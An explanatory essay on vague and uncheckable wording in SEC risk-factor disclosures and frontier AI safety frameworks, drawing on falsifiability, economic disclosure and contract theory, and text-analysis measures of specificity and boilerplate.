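# Vagueness and Unfalsifiability in Corporate Risk Disclosures and AI Safety Plans

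## Risk disclosures, AI safety frameworks and what makes a statement checkable

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must tell investors about their most significant risks each year, in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports. The leading developers of artificial intelligence publish policies, at first purely by choice, on how they will test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Critics say the wording of both kinds of document is often so general, or leaves the company so much discretion, that no later event could show a statement to be wrong or a promise to be broken. An investor comparing two oil companies learns little from a risk statement that either could have made, and such promises give a government little help in deciding whether to rely on a developer's word.

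### Risk factors in company filings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires public companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K. The report describes the business and includes the accounts and management's discussion of the results. Before a company sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Risk factors long belonged in the registration statement, where the SEC asked for the factors that made the offering "speculative or risky".

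In 2005 the SEC extended the risk factor requirement to the 10-K, as a new section called Item 1A. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2005), applied the same standard to annual reports as to registration statements. Companies had to write the section in plain English and update it each quarter if the risks had materially changed, though the SEC discouraged them from simply repeating it. According to Compliance Week, the requirement applied to fiscal years ending on or after 1 December 2005. Some companies and lawyers had objected that a separate section was unnecessary because annual reports already described risks elsewhere. The SEC answered that a dedicated section would benefit investors. It also noted that many companies had included risk factors voluntarily for years, partly because US law protects forward-looking statements accompanied by suitable warnings.

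The SEC told companies not to "present risks that could apply to any issuer or any offering" and to explain how each risk affected them. But *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) points out that the SEC asked only for a description in words. A company need not estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost, which leaves the drafters a great deal of discretion. Their readers include investors, the bank analysts who value the shares, and SEC staff, who review filings and write to companies about weak passages. Judges also read the section if the share price collapses and shareholders sue.

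### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than half of the twelve frameworks dated from 2025.

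Most AI safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer starts with a route to catastrophe, such as an amateur using a model to make a biological weapon, and names a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make that route possible. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The developer then runs evaluations, tests meant to draw out everything the model can do, and compares the results with the threshold. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere, and others limit what ordinary users can get out of the model. If the safeguards fall short, the developer holds back the release or,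 at a higher threshold, stops development.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "if-then commitments" for these rules, under which a company commits to taking a certain action if a model has a certain capability. The rules have already had some effect. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not established that their new models could help someone build a biological weapon, but each company added protections because its tests could not rule this out.

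METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting development in eight, and some provision for accountability and for revising the policy in all twelve. Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on the risks of particular uses than on catastrophe. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California and the European Union have since regulated some of their contents.

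### From falsifiability to checkability

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would disprove it. "There is a white raven somewhere" is not, because however many black ravens people find, there could still be a white one elsewhere. A falsifiable theory need not be false or even doubtful, but it must rule something out. Popper thought that Alfred Adler's psychology ruled out nothing, since an Adlerian could attribute both a man drowning a child and a man dying to save one to the same feeling of inferiority.

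Company documents need a somewhat wider test, partly because much of their content is promises, which are kept or broken rather than true or false. The test must also cover who can check a statement, since anyone can look for black swans, but the facts about a company are often on its own servers. A statement is checkable if a reader can say in advance what observation would show it to be false or broken, and who could make that observation. The observation needed depends on whether the statement is a warning, a factual claim or a promise.

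Suppose a company warns that a cyberattack could disrupt its operations. The warning holds even if no attack comes, because the company never claimed that one would, and it looks prescient if an attack shuts the business for a month. Refuting it would require showing that an attack could not have disrupted operations at all, which is practically impossible for any business that uses computers. Like Popper's white raven statement, the warning is a claim that something exists, in this case a possibility, and it rules out almost nothing.

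A warning that an attack "could" happen can be checked in two ways. First, readers naturally take "could" to mean "has not yet", so if the company issued the warning in April after an attack in March, the implied claim is false. (Courts decide how far that counts in law.) Second, the company might attach a probability. One outcome cannot refute a forecast of "a 10% chance this year", but a few hundred such forecasts can be refuted as a group if 40% of the events happen.

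A factual claim such as "our risk is low" rules out a high risk, but nobody can observe a risk directly. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 50. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 99% on the developer's figure and 82% on the critic's, so they are only weak evidence for the developer's figure. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the critic's figure by 20 to 1, but outsiders need to assess the claim before one happens. To do that, they need to know what "low" means and then examine the grounds for the claim, such as which tests the company ran, what the model scored and how the safeguards held up under attack. An earnings forecast can be compared with actual earnings within months. Hope and colleagues note from earlier accounting research that risk disclosures allow no such comparison, though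 they add that specific detail makes a disclosure easier to verify afterwards.

A company breaks a promise of the form "we will do Y if Z happens" only if Z happens and it does not do Y. In its framework, for example, Meta promises that "we will stop development" if it assesses a model as having reached its critical risk threshold and cannot mitigate the risk. Anyone who saw Meta make that assessment, find no mitigation and continue training would have caught a breach. Until Z happens, the company keeps its promise without having to do anything, so it matters a lot who decides whether Z has happened. Here Meta decides both whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the risk can be mitigated.

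Promises also need a deadline. A company that promises better tests without giving a date can always say it is still working on them. Magic, which develops coding models, avoided this problem by committing to have detailed evaluations of dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models.

Risk factor sections consist mostly of warnings, and frameworks mostly of promises. Factual claims appear in both, but they belong most naturally in risk reports, where a developer argues from evidence about how much risk its models currently pose. Readers can fairly ask whether a company has written the most checkable statement its knowledge allows, but it would be unfair to fault a warning for not being a promise.

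### Four faults that go by the name of vagueness

Critics who call one of these documents vague may mean any of several things. Philosophers reserve the word for terms without a clear boundary, like "heap" or "bald", and the frameworks contain many such terms. For example, Google DeepMind sets one of its weapons thresholds at the point where a model's help to attackers with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". A pandemic qualifies and a single poisoning presumably does not, but for harms in between, two honest assessors could read the text correctly, study the same test results and still disagree.

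A generic warning can be clear but useless because it applies to any company. Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, warned in its 10-K for fiscal 2009 that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. Any firm with a pension fund could give the same warning. Hope and colleagues report that Rufus Decker, an SEC reviewer, called the passage "too broad and generic" and did not see why the risk would be unique to Eagle.

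Discretionary language removes the obligation from a commitment. xAI introduces its framework as an account of the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models, so it complies with that sentence whether or not it uses them. METR observes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most developers do, but precise benchmarks do not bind a company that is free to ignore them.

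Some statements are exact, particular and binding, but outsiders still cannot check them because they cannot see the facts. NVIDIA gives its models a risk score from 1 to 5. At the top score, it calls for a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee, and NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee would qualify. Whether the committee approved the assessment is a clear yes-or-no question, but a reader who sees neither the score nor the committee's decision cannot answer it. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have so far done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because the companies release little information and no standardised external audit exists.

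These faults need different repairs. A definition or a number would make "severe" clearer, and details about the company would make the pension warning more specific. xAI would have to write "will", and NVIDIA would have to give outsiders access. Some sentences need more than one repair. For example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at its High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but "sufficiently" has no clear cutoff and OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

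Some loose terms are justified. Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while people are still learning how to assess frontier risks. That seems a fair defence of an imprecise threshold, since a number that nobody knows how to measure would be no easier to check. It is a much weaker defence of saying that a company "may" act, because a company can be unsure exactly where the danger begins and still commit to a course of action once it judges that the danger is there.

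### The complaint in 2016

Investors were complaining about generic risk factors well before any AI developer had a safety framework. The Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute, which sponsored research for investors, made an early and systematic complaint in January 2016. In announcing its study, *The Corporate Risk Factor Disclosure Landscape*, the IRRC Institute (2016) described the disclosures as vague, repetitive and "boilerplate", meaning wording so widely reused that readers learn little from it about the company. Jon Lukomnik, the institute's executive director, sent the full study to the SEC. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* also quotes him complaining of a "laundry list of generic risks".

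The accounting firm Ernst & Young did most of the research. It took the five largest US companies in each of ten sectors, worth about $8 trillion together, and classified some 1,100 risk factors from their latest 10-Ks. The average company listed 22 risks in about 6,200 words. The researchers then looked for four things in each risk factor:

| What the researchers looked for | Share of risk factors |
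|---|---|
| An effect on the company, beyond "X may adversely affect the company" | 91% |
| Specific detail, such as an amount, a proper name or a development at the company | 35% |
| Something the company does to manage the risk | 20% |
| How the risk is changing | 19% |

The researchers judged that most of the effects counted in the 91% were vague, often just a mention of demand, competition or profitability. The 35% is also generous, because one name or number was enough for a risk factor to count as specific, even if the rest of it was boilerplate, and some of the detail only repeated what the company had disclosed elsewhere in the 10-K. Health care companies gave specific detail in 47% of their risk factors and energy companies in 22%, but with five companies in each sector, one or two drafters could account for much of that gap. The sample also covers only very large companies at one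 point in time, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

More important for checkability, the study measured detail, which does not by itself make a statement refutable. A drug company that names a rival whose new product "could" cut its sales is being specific, but its statement holds whether or not sales fall. The best passages in the study were about cybersecurity, where some companies described their encryption, back-up systems and network monitoring. These are fairly clear factual claims, but an investor has no obvious way to check them.

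In 2020 the SEC tried to address the length of risk factor sections by requiring a summary for any that ran past fifteen pages. Many companies kept the long version and added the summary, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026). In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, asked whether risk factors were meant to inform investors or to shield companies from lawsuits. He blamed fear of "hindsight litigation" for the habit of listing nearly everything that might go wrong, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). He suggested publishing the risks that nearly every company faces in a single separate document that companies could refer to. He also suggested protecting companies from liability for leaving out the effects of well-known events that affect most businesses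 in the same way.

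## Why a company may prefer vague wording: the theory

Atkins blamed fear of lawsuits for generic risk factors, but a company can have reasons to be vague even if nobody can sue it. Economists and legal scholars have modelled several of these reasons since the early 1980s. Most of the models concern sellers, advisers or merging companies, so applying them to risk disclosures or safety frameworks takes some care. They are still useful because they make different predictions about when wording will be vague.

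### Cheap talk

Suppose a company knows how risky it is and investors do not. It can tell them anything without penalty, and they cannot check. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the listener knows the two sides' interests differ, an informed speaker can credibly reveal only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. The ranges get coarser as those interests move further apart. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist and confirmed the theorem.

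In the usual worked example, which *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) also uses, a speaker wants the listener to believe a number higher than the true one. A company wants investors to believe its risk is lower than it is, so the example here reverses the direction. Let the risk r lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Investors want their estimate a to be accurate, so their loss is (a − r)². The company wants the estimate to be lower than the true risk by a fixed amount b, so its loss is (a − (r − b))². Everyone knows b.

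If b = 0.1 and investors believed whatever figure the company gave, a company with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. Investors would expect this and add 0.1, so the company would report 0.3 instead, and investors would soon learn nothing from the figures.

Two rough labels can survive, however. Suppose companies say "low" for risks up to some boundary t and "high" above it. Investors who hear "low" estimate the midpoint of that range, t/2, and those who hear "high" estimate (1 + t)/2. A company exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the labels, or companies just to one side of it would switch. Since that company wants investors to believe t − b, this value must lie halfway between the two estimates:

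t − b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.7, and investors estimate the risk at 0.35 if the company says "low" and 0.85 if it says "high". A company whose risk is 0.7 wants investors to believe 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both estimates. A company at 0.65 wants them to believe 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "low". A company at 0.75 wants them to believe 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it says "high".

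"Low" covers 70% of the scale and "high" only 30%, so the reassuring word is the vaguer of the two. A third label would be credible only if b were below 1/12, or about 0.083. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 1, so every company says "low" and investors learn nothing.

The company gains nothing from being vague in this model. It uses rough labels because investors would not believe anything more precise. Investors' average squared error is about 0.031 with two labels, 0.083 with no information and zero with honest figures. The company's average loss is always 0.01 (b²) higher than theirs, so it would do better if it could commit to honest figures before learning its risk.

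Blume and colleagues found that a small chance of misunderstanding can even make communication more accurate. Readers who know that an alarming message may be a mistake lower their estimate of the risk, which makes the riskiest companies more willing to send one. In their example with b = 0.1, a 1 in 126 chance that a message is garbled reduces the average error by about 3%, which is too little to justify unclear writing.

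The assumption about what the company wants matters much more. A company at 0.75 tells the truth because it does not want investors to underestimate its risk by too much. If companies only wanted the highest possible share price, they would all say "low" whatever the truth. The two-label result therefore fits a company that would also lose something if investors were badly mistaken, such as its credibility the following year.

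The result also depends on lying carrying no penalty, which is not true of statements in a 10-K. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for misstatement. Applied to risk, the model predicts that companies will understate their figures and investors will adjust them back up. Investors can then infer much of the truth, except at the safe end of the scale, where many companies make the same lowest claim. They learn more as the penalty for lying rises.

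### Why silence should look like bad news

In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom assumed instead that readers can verify whatever a company says. In their models, a company can therefore withhold information but cannot lie. They concluded that nearly every company will disclose everything.

Suppose five similar companies have yearly chances of a major accident of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Investors know these figures but not which company has which. If all five stay silent, investors assume the average, 3%, for each. The two safest companies therefore gain by publishing their figures. The average of the remaining three is then 4%, so the 3% company publishes too. That raises the average of the last two to 4.5%, so the 4% company also publishes. Investors can then work out that the company still silent has a 5% risk.

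Under these assumptions, vague wording does not help the riskiest company. If it truthfully says that its risk is "between 2% and 5%", a sceptical investor assumes 5%, because a company that could prove a lower figure would have done so. A generic risk factor should therefore hurt the company as much as admitting to a high risk. Yet most of the risk factors in the IRRC Institute's study had no specific detail, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions fails in practice.

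One assumption that may not hold is that disclosure is free. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) assumes that publishing a fact has a cost, for instance because competitors can use it. Accountants call this a proprietary cost. A manufacturer that names the only supplier of a crucial part helps investors judge its risk, but also shows rivals which supplier to approach.

In a simplified version, risk again lies evenly between 0 and 1, and each 0.1 of risk that investors perceive takes $10 million off a company's value. Publishing the true figure costs $10 million. Companies with risks up to 0.8 publish, and investors assume an average of 0.9 for the rest. A company at exactly 0.8 loses $90 million whether it publishes ($80 million for its risk plus $10 million for publishing) or stays silent. If publishing costs $25 million, the cutoff falls to 0.5, and at $50 million no company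 publishes.

In Verrecchia's model, investors still treat silence as bad news, but they can no longer tell whether a quiet company is hiding something from them or from its competitors. Hope and colleagues later found that companies with high proprietary costs write less specific risk factors. Similar reasoning applies to contracts. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, recommends that lawyers use a vague term if a precise one would reveal important confidential information or send a damaging signal.

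Investors may also not know whether the company has the information at all. A developer that never tested its model for a dangerous ability has no result to publish, so its silence looks the same as that of a developer with an alarming result. Vague statements make the problem worse because readers can mistake them for disclosure. "We have assessed this risk and consider it acceptable" reports no result, but the reader has to notice the omission, which is harder in a long list of risks. The statement also gives a sceptical reader no worst value to assume, whereas "between 2% and 5%" would let them assume 5%.

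### Liability

A company that runs software for hospitals could promise, "We will restore service within 24 hours of any cyberattack." Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 10% a year, 30% of such attacks would take longer than a day to fix, and breaking the promise would cost $50 million in settlements and legal fees. The promise's expected cost is then 0.10 × 0.30 × $50 million, or $1.5 million a year. The company could instead warn that "a cyberattack could interrupt our services for an extended period." No outage could contradict that warning, so its expected cost from breach is zero. Unless customers or investors value the promise at more than $1.5 million a year, the company does better with the warning.

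The wording can also change what the company does. If a back-up system costing $1 million a year would bring every recovery under 24 hours, the company that made the promise has a reason to buy it. The company that issued the warning would save nothing in legal costs by buying it, so it may accept longer outages.

A warning can also protect a company's other statements, such as earnings forecasts, under the legal safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of missing its forecast, split equally among four causes, and a lawsuit over a miss would cost $10 million. Warning about one cause saves an expected $0.5 million. A broad warning that covers all four saves an expected $2 million if courts accept it, so it is the better choice if they do so more than a quarter of the time. Describing each of the four causes separately would give the same protection against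 causes the company can foresee, which may help explain why risk factor sections are long as well as general, but only broad wording also covers causes that nobody thought of.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) also argues that a specific warning covers fewer of the things that could go wrong. On this view, a company minimises its total cost of disclosure, including any penalty from investors for unhelpful text and any trouble with judges and the SEC. It may accept a somewhat lower share price in return for fewer lost lawsuits. The argument fails if courts treat generic warnings as worthless, as Congress and the SEC say they should.

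### Rules fixed too early

Vagueness adopted for the reasons so far does little for the reader. The best defence of vague terms is that a precise rule written before anyone knows what will happen may turn out to be wrong, so both sides may do better by leaving the question open.

*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) applies this argument to company takeovers. Months can pass between signing a takeover agreement and completing it, and the agreement usually lets the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the target's business. Lawyers called for numerical definitions after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the financial crisis, but the parties mostly kept the vague phrase, even though they knew how to write precise terms. For example, the agreement between the drug companies Pfizer and Wyeth barred Wyeth from spending over $50 million on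 any one acquisition before completion, but elsewhere it required only "reasonable best efforts".

A numerical threshold can give the wrong result in either direction. If the buyer may withdraw whenever the target's share price falls by 30%, a market slump could release it from a good deal. If the target loses its best customers while the market is rising, the price may hold up and leave the buyer bound to a bad one. A court deciding whether a change was "material" can consider its cause and how long the damage is likely to last.

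Vague terms are also cheaper to write. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), Scott and Triantis describe a choice between spending money on drafting and spending it on enforcement. Working out a precise rule for an unlikely event is often a waste, since the parties will probably never need it. Choi and Triantis doubt that drafting costs fully explain vague terms in multibillion-dollar deals, where the parties could use share prices and earnings as measures and a dispute can be ruinous.

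Contract theorists had generally assumed that parties avoid terms that are expensive to enforce. Triantis (2002) began to question this assumption in *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms*. Choi and Triantis go further and argue that the expense itself can be useful. In their main example, a target company is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller. Unless the seller spends $40 million on precautions before completion, the business will suffer a shock that halves both values. The precautions are worthwhile because they leave the two sides with a combined $60 million ($100 million less the $40 million), compared with $50 million without them.

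Suppose first that the contract lets the buyer withdraw if some financial measure is low. Checking the measure costs nothing, and it detects the shock 75% of the time. A seller who skips the precautions still has a 25% chance of forcing the sale at the full price, and otherwise renegotiates to $50 million. If the price is P, in millions, the seller gets an average of 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × P without the precautions and P − 40 with them. The seller gains from taking the precautions only if P is above about $103 million, which is more than the business is worth to the buyer. The seller therefore skips them, and the two sides end up with $50 million.

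Now suppose that the contract says only "material adverse change", that a court would decide correctly only 60% of the time, and that a trial would cost each side $25 million. After a shock, a seller who sues for the contract price of $100 million has a 40% chance of gaining $60 million (the price less the $40 million the business is still worth to the seller). The claim is worth $24 million on average, which is less than the cost of the trial, so the seller accepts $50 million instead of going to court. Taking the precautions would have earned the seller $60 million ($100 million less $40 million), so a sensible seller takes them. The vague clause therefore produces the better result even though the judge is less accurate.

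The benefit is sensitive to these figures. If the trial cost $20 million, the seller would sue even after a shock, and the benefit would disappear. When $60 million is at stake, and the chance of winning is 60% for a good claim and 40% for a bad one, suing must cost between $24 million and $36 million to deter only the bad claims. Choi and Triantis note that parties can adjust the stakes with break-up fees, or the costs with arbitration clauses.

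Their argument also applies only when the other party can enforce the term. Vague clauses have force in takeovers. In 2007, for example, the investment firm Lone Star invoked one against Accredited Home Lenders, a mortgage company it had agreed to buy for about $400 million, and the two settled on a price of $295 million. A reader of an AI developer's framework usually has no contract to enforce, so the screening effect of legal costs does not apply.

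The argument about wrong numbers does apply to AI safety plans. A developer that promises to halt when a model scores 70% on some test may find that harmless models reach that score while dangerous ones fall below it. A developer can also evade a precise rule by training or configuring a model to score 69%. These are real reasons to leave a threshold open, and developers have offered similar ones for keeping their commitments flexible.

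Uncertainty about future models is a good reason to leave decisions to later judgment, provided that whoever makes them wants to get the answer right. Suppose that 20 of 100 future models are dangerous, and that a fixed test classifies 75% of models correctly. It misses 5 dangerous models and needlessly stops 20 safe ones. Under a vague standard, an independent panel that judges each model on current knowledge, and is right 90% of the time, misses 2 and needlessly stops 8. But if the developer makes the same judgments itself, and talks itself into releasing half the models it recognises as dangerous, it releases the 2 it misses and 9 of the 18 it recognises. That makes 11 dangerous models, more than twice as many as under the fixed test.

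Contract theory offers another reason to be careful about who holds the discretion that vague wording creates. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Sanga, 2017) describes the idea that if nobody can verify part of one side's performance, the best contract may give the other side some discretion. For example, an employer who cannot prove that work was careless can still withhold a discretionary bonus. A safety framework usually does the reverse by leaving the discretion with the developer, whose diligence outsiders cannot see.

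A document can also combine vague and precise wording. Thomas recommends a vague term with precise examples where precision is otherwise desirable but a precise term would contain errors or invite evasion. A developer could keep a general standard for "severe" harm and list a few cases that definitely meet it.

### What rivals promise

A binding promise can also cost more when competitors have not made it. Suppose two AI developers are each deciding whether to promise to hold back every new model for several months of safety testing. The testing costs $10 million, and the promise brings in $20 million of business from cautious customers. If only one developer makes the promise, it loses $30 million of business from impatient customers to the other.

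Each developer gains $10 million if both promise and nothing if neither does. If only one developer promises, it loses $20 million and its rival gains $30 million. Each is therefore better off not promising, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both promised than if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A vague promise can be attractive to each company. If "we will test our models as appropriate" earns even $5 million of goodwill without delaying a release, the company is better off making that promise than saying nothing. This could explain why a company publishes a framework but keeps its main commitments vague.

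A conditional promise might work better. If one developer credibly offers to hold back its models for as long as the other does the same, joining is worth $10 million to the second developer and refusing is worth nothing. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, under which the developer judges a model's risk relative to rival models or may lower its safeguards if rivals lack them. Such a clause can support cooperation if everyone can see whether rivals are complying. If the developer alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, the clause may only let it escape its commitment. A law that bound both developers would solve the problem directly.

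Drafters also have reasons to avoid precise or unusual wording. Choi and Triantis point out that the side that asks for precise terms may seem to expect a dispute. They add that a lawyer who departs from the usual wording faces the drawbacks immediately and gets little credit if the new wording prevents a lawsuit years later. Familiar wording is also useful because courts and other lawyers already know how to read it.

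### Where the explanations disagree

A vague sentence reads the same whatever the motive behind it, so to tell the explanations apart we have to look at which companies are vague, and when. One test is how companies respond to heavier penalties for false statements. In Kartik's model they reveal more, because every company has to make some claim about its risk. In the hospital software example the company uses vaguer wording, because it can switch to a warning that cannot be false. Another test is what a low-risk company does when its rivals say little. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning it would say more to stand out from them, while under the competition argument it would avoid promises that only it would have to keep.

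| Explanation | Wording should be vaguer when | Prediction that conflicts with another |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, with a cost of lying | The company's interests are further from its readers' | Heavier penalties for falsehood make statements more informative |
| Full disclosure | Disclosure is costly, or readers cannot tell what the company knows | A low-risk company is precise when its rivals are vague |
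| Liability | Lawsuits are expensive and broad wording wins them | Heavier penalties for falsehood make statements vaguer |
| Uncertainty | Nobody yet knows which rule will turn out right | Wording becomes more precise as knowledge improves, even if lawsuits remain expensive |
| Competition | Rivals have made no binding promise | A low-risk company stays vague when its rivals are vague |

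## How researchers measure specificity and boilerplate in text

To test these explanations, researchers have to score the wording of thousands of documents, far more than they could read. Most therefore count names, phrases that many companies share, or sentences repeated from the previous year. These counts are quick and repeatable, but they measure what a reader wants to know only indirectly, and they can be wrong in ways that matter for safety promises.

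### Counting names and figures

Hope and colleagues built a score called Specificity on the idea that "Microsoft" tells an investor more than "a supplier". A program finds every name of a person, place or organisation in the risk factor section, and every percentage, sum of money, time and date. Then:

Specificity = names and figures ÷ total words

The researchers' example sentence, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", has nine words and two names, so it scores 2/9, or 0.22. The vaguer version, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", has ten words and no names, so it scores zero. In their main tests, they removed filler words before counting. Without "our", "on" and "for", the first sentence would score 2/6, or 0.33.

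Real filings score much lower, averaging 0.054 across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, or about five names and figures per 100 words. Risk factor sections scored lower than the rest of the 10-K. Utilities, mining companies and transport companies had the highest scores. Some of the gap between industries probably reflects the type of business rather than how candid the disclosures are, since a mining company has locations to name and a consultancy may not.

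To check the score against human judgment, the researchers drew 95 risk factor sections, 19 from each fifth of the ranking, and asked accounting students to rate how specific they were. The average rating fell steadily from the top fifth to the bottom. The agreement was weaker for individual documents, with a correlation of 0.51 across 94 responses, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Each document seems to have had only one reader, so it is unclear how much of the remaining variation reflects differences between students. The score is therefore better suited to comparing large groups of companies than to judging one filing.

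The researchers also cite a September 2015 lawsuit in which shareholders sued Wayfair, an online furniture seller, for not naming its competitor Overstock in its risk factors. They see the suit as a sign that investors care about names. This is weak evidence, because a complaint shows only what the plaintiffs were prepared to argue.

The score covers only the risks that a company chooses to describe, so omitting the worst one doesn't lower the score. It can also miss changes from one year to the next. Hope and colleagues note that a company could completely rewrite its risk factors and get the same score as the year before.

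### Counting shared phrases

Researchers can measure boilerplate more directly by looking for wording that many companies use. In *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) did this for the English-language annual reports of more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States. They listed every run of four words within a sentence and counted how many reports from the same country contained it. If at least 60% did, they flagged each sentence with that phrase as possible boilerplate.

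Some very common phrases are harmless, such as "as a result of", and others are wording that the law requires. To remove these, the researchers excluded any sentence with a phrase that appeared in more than 80% of the country's reports, or in at least 75% of the reports from all countries together. What remained gave the score:

Boilerplate = words in flagged sentences ÷ total words

Suppose 650 of a country's 1,000 reports contain the phrase "adversely affect our business". A 25-word sentence with that phrase counts as 25 words of boilerplate, even if the other 21 words name a supplier and a contract date. The researchers also tried two stricter versions of the measure. One excluded sentences with informative numbers, and the other counted a sentence only if common phrases and filler words made up at least 60% of it. Neither changed their conclusions.

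The upper limit has the odd effect of excluding the most common wording. A warning that 70% of companies use counts as boilerplate, but it would no longer count if another 15% copied it.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence had no human ratings to compare with their boilerplate score, so they checked whether it changed as they expected. For example, after companies had to adopt international accounting standards, their scores fell relative to those of companies that did not. This is weaker support than the student ratings because it assumes that the new standards reduced boilerplate.

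Researchers have used both scores to measure "boilerplate", but *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* argues that they capture different things. One score detects unspecific wording, and the other detects standardised wording. For example, a sentence about complying with "the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002" contains a date but could appear in thousands of filings. The sentence "Our founder's habit of setting prices by instinct may not suit a larger company" contains no name or figure, but probably no other company would write it.

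The shared-phrase method needs many documents. With only the twelve frontier safety frameworks that METR listed in 2025, a phrase would have to appear in eight or nine of them to reach the 60% cut-off and stay under the 80% limit. The resulting score would mean very little because it would depend on such a narrow range.

### Separating new content from standard content

A company can also say something new without naming anyone. In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*, Hanley and Hoberg (2010) tried to capture new content by measuring how much of a prospectus could be predicted from other prospectuses. They studied 1,750 US companies that went public between August 1996 and October 2005.

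The first step turns each document into a list of word counts. In a toy example, one prospectus reads "they sell potatoes and they sell corn" and another reads "they sold knives". Removing "they" and "and" and changing "sold" to "sell" leaves four distinct words across the two documents, which are sell, potato, corn and knife. The counts are (2, 1, 1, 0) for the first document and (1, 0, 0, 1) for the second. Each count is then divided by the document's total so that longer documents don't get higher values, which gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.50, 0, 0, 0.50). The lists in the actual study had 5,803 entries.

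The second step compares each prospectus with two groups. One contains the prospectuses that any company filed in the previous 90 days. The other contains those that companies in the same industry filed between 91 days and a year earlier. A regression finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the new document:

word's share = a × share in recent filings + b × share in industry filings + remainder

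The weights a and b measure how much standard content the prospectus has. Its informative content is the sum of the remainders, ignoring their signs. If the regression predicts that "potato" will make up 5% of the words and it makes up 25%, that adds 20 percentage points. If the regression predicts 10% for "corn" and the word never appears, that adds another 10. Omitting a usual word therefore counts as informative, just as adding an unusual one does.

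Hanley and Hoberg believed that informative content in a prospectus came from investigating the company before the sale. Consistent with this, they found that prospectuses with more informative content came with higher legal and audit fees. The initial prices in these offerings were also more accurate, but unusual marketing language was associated with less accurate prices. New wording is therefore not always useful.

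Word counts also discard grammar. "We will halt if the model is not safe" and "We will not halt if the model is safe" contain the same words, so a method that only counts words cannot tell them apart. Losing the grammar hardly matters for a description of a potato business, but it can obscure what a promise commits a company to do.

### Repetition and the growth of the 10-K

The same lists of word counts can show how far a company has changed its text since last year. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists A and B:

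similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The potato and knife sellers score 2 ÷ (√6 × √2), or 0.58. Scores range from 0, for documents with no words in common, to 1, for documents with the same proportions of every word.

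The meaning of a high similarity score depends on which reports are compared. A high score between a company's reports for two successive years suggests that little has been updated. Lang and Stice-Lawrence also compared each report with those of up to 30 companies of similar size in the same industry. They counted shared vocabulary in a company's favour because it should help investors compare businesses, although they treated shared phrases as a fault.

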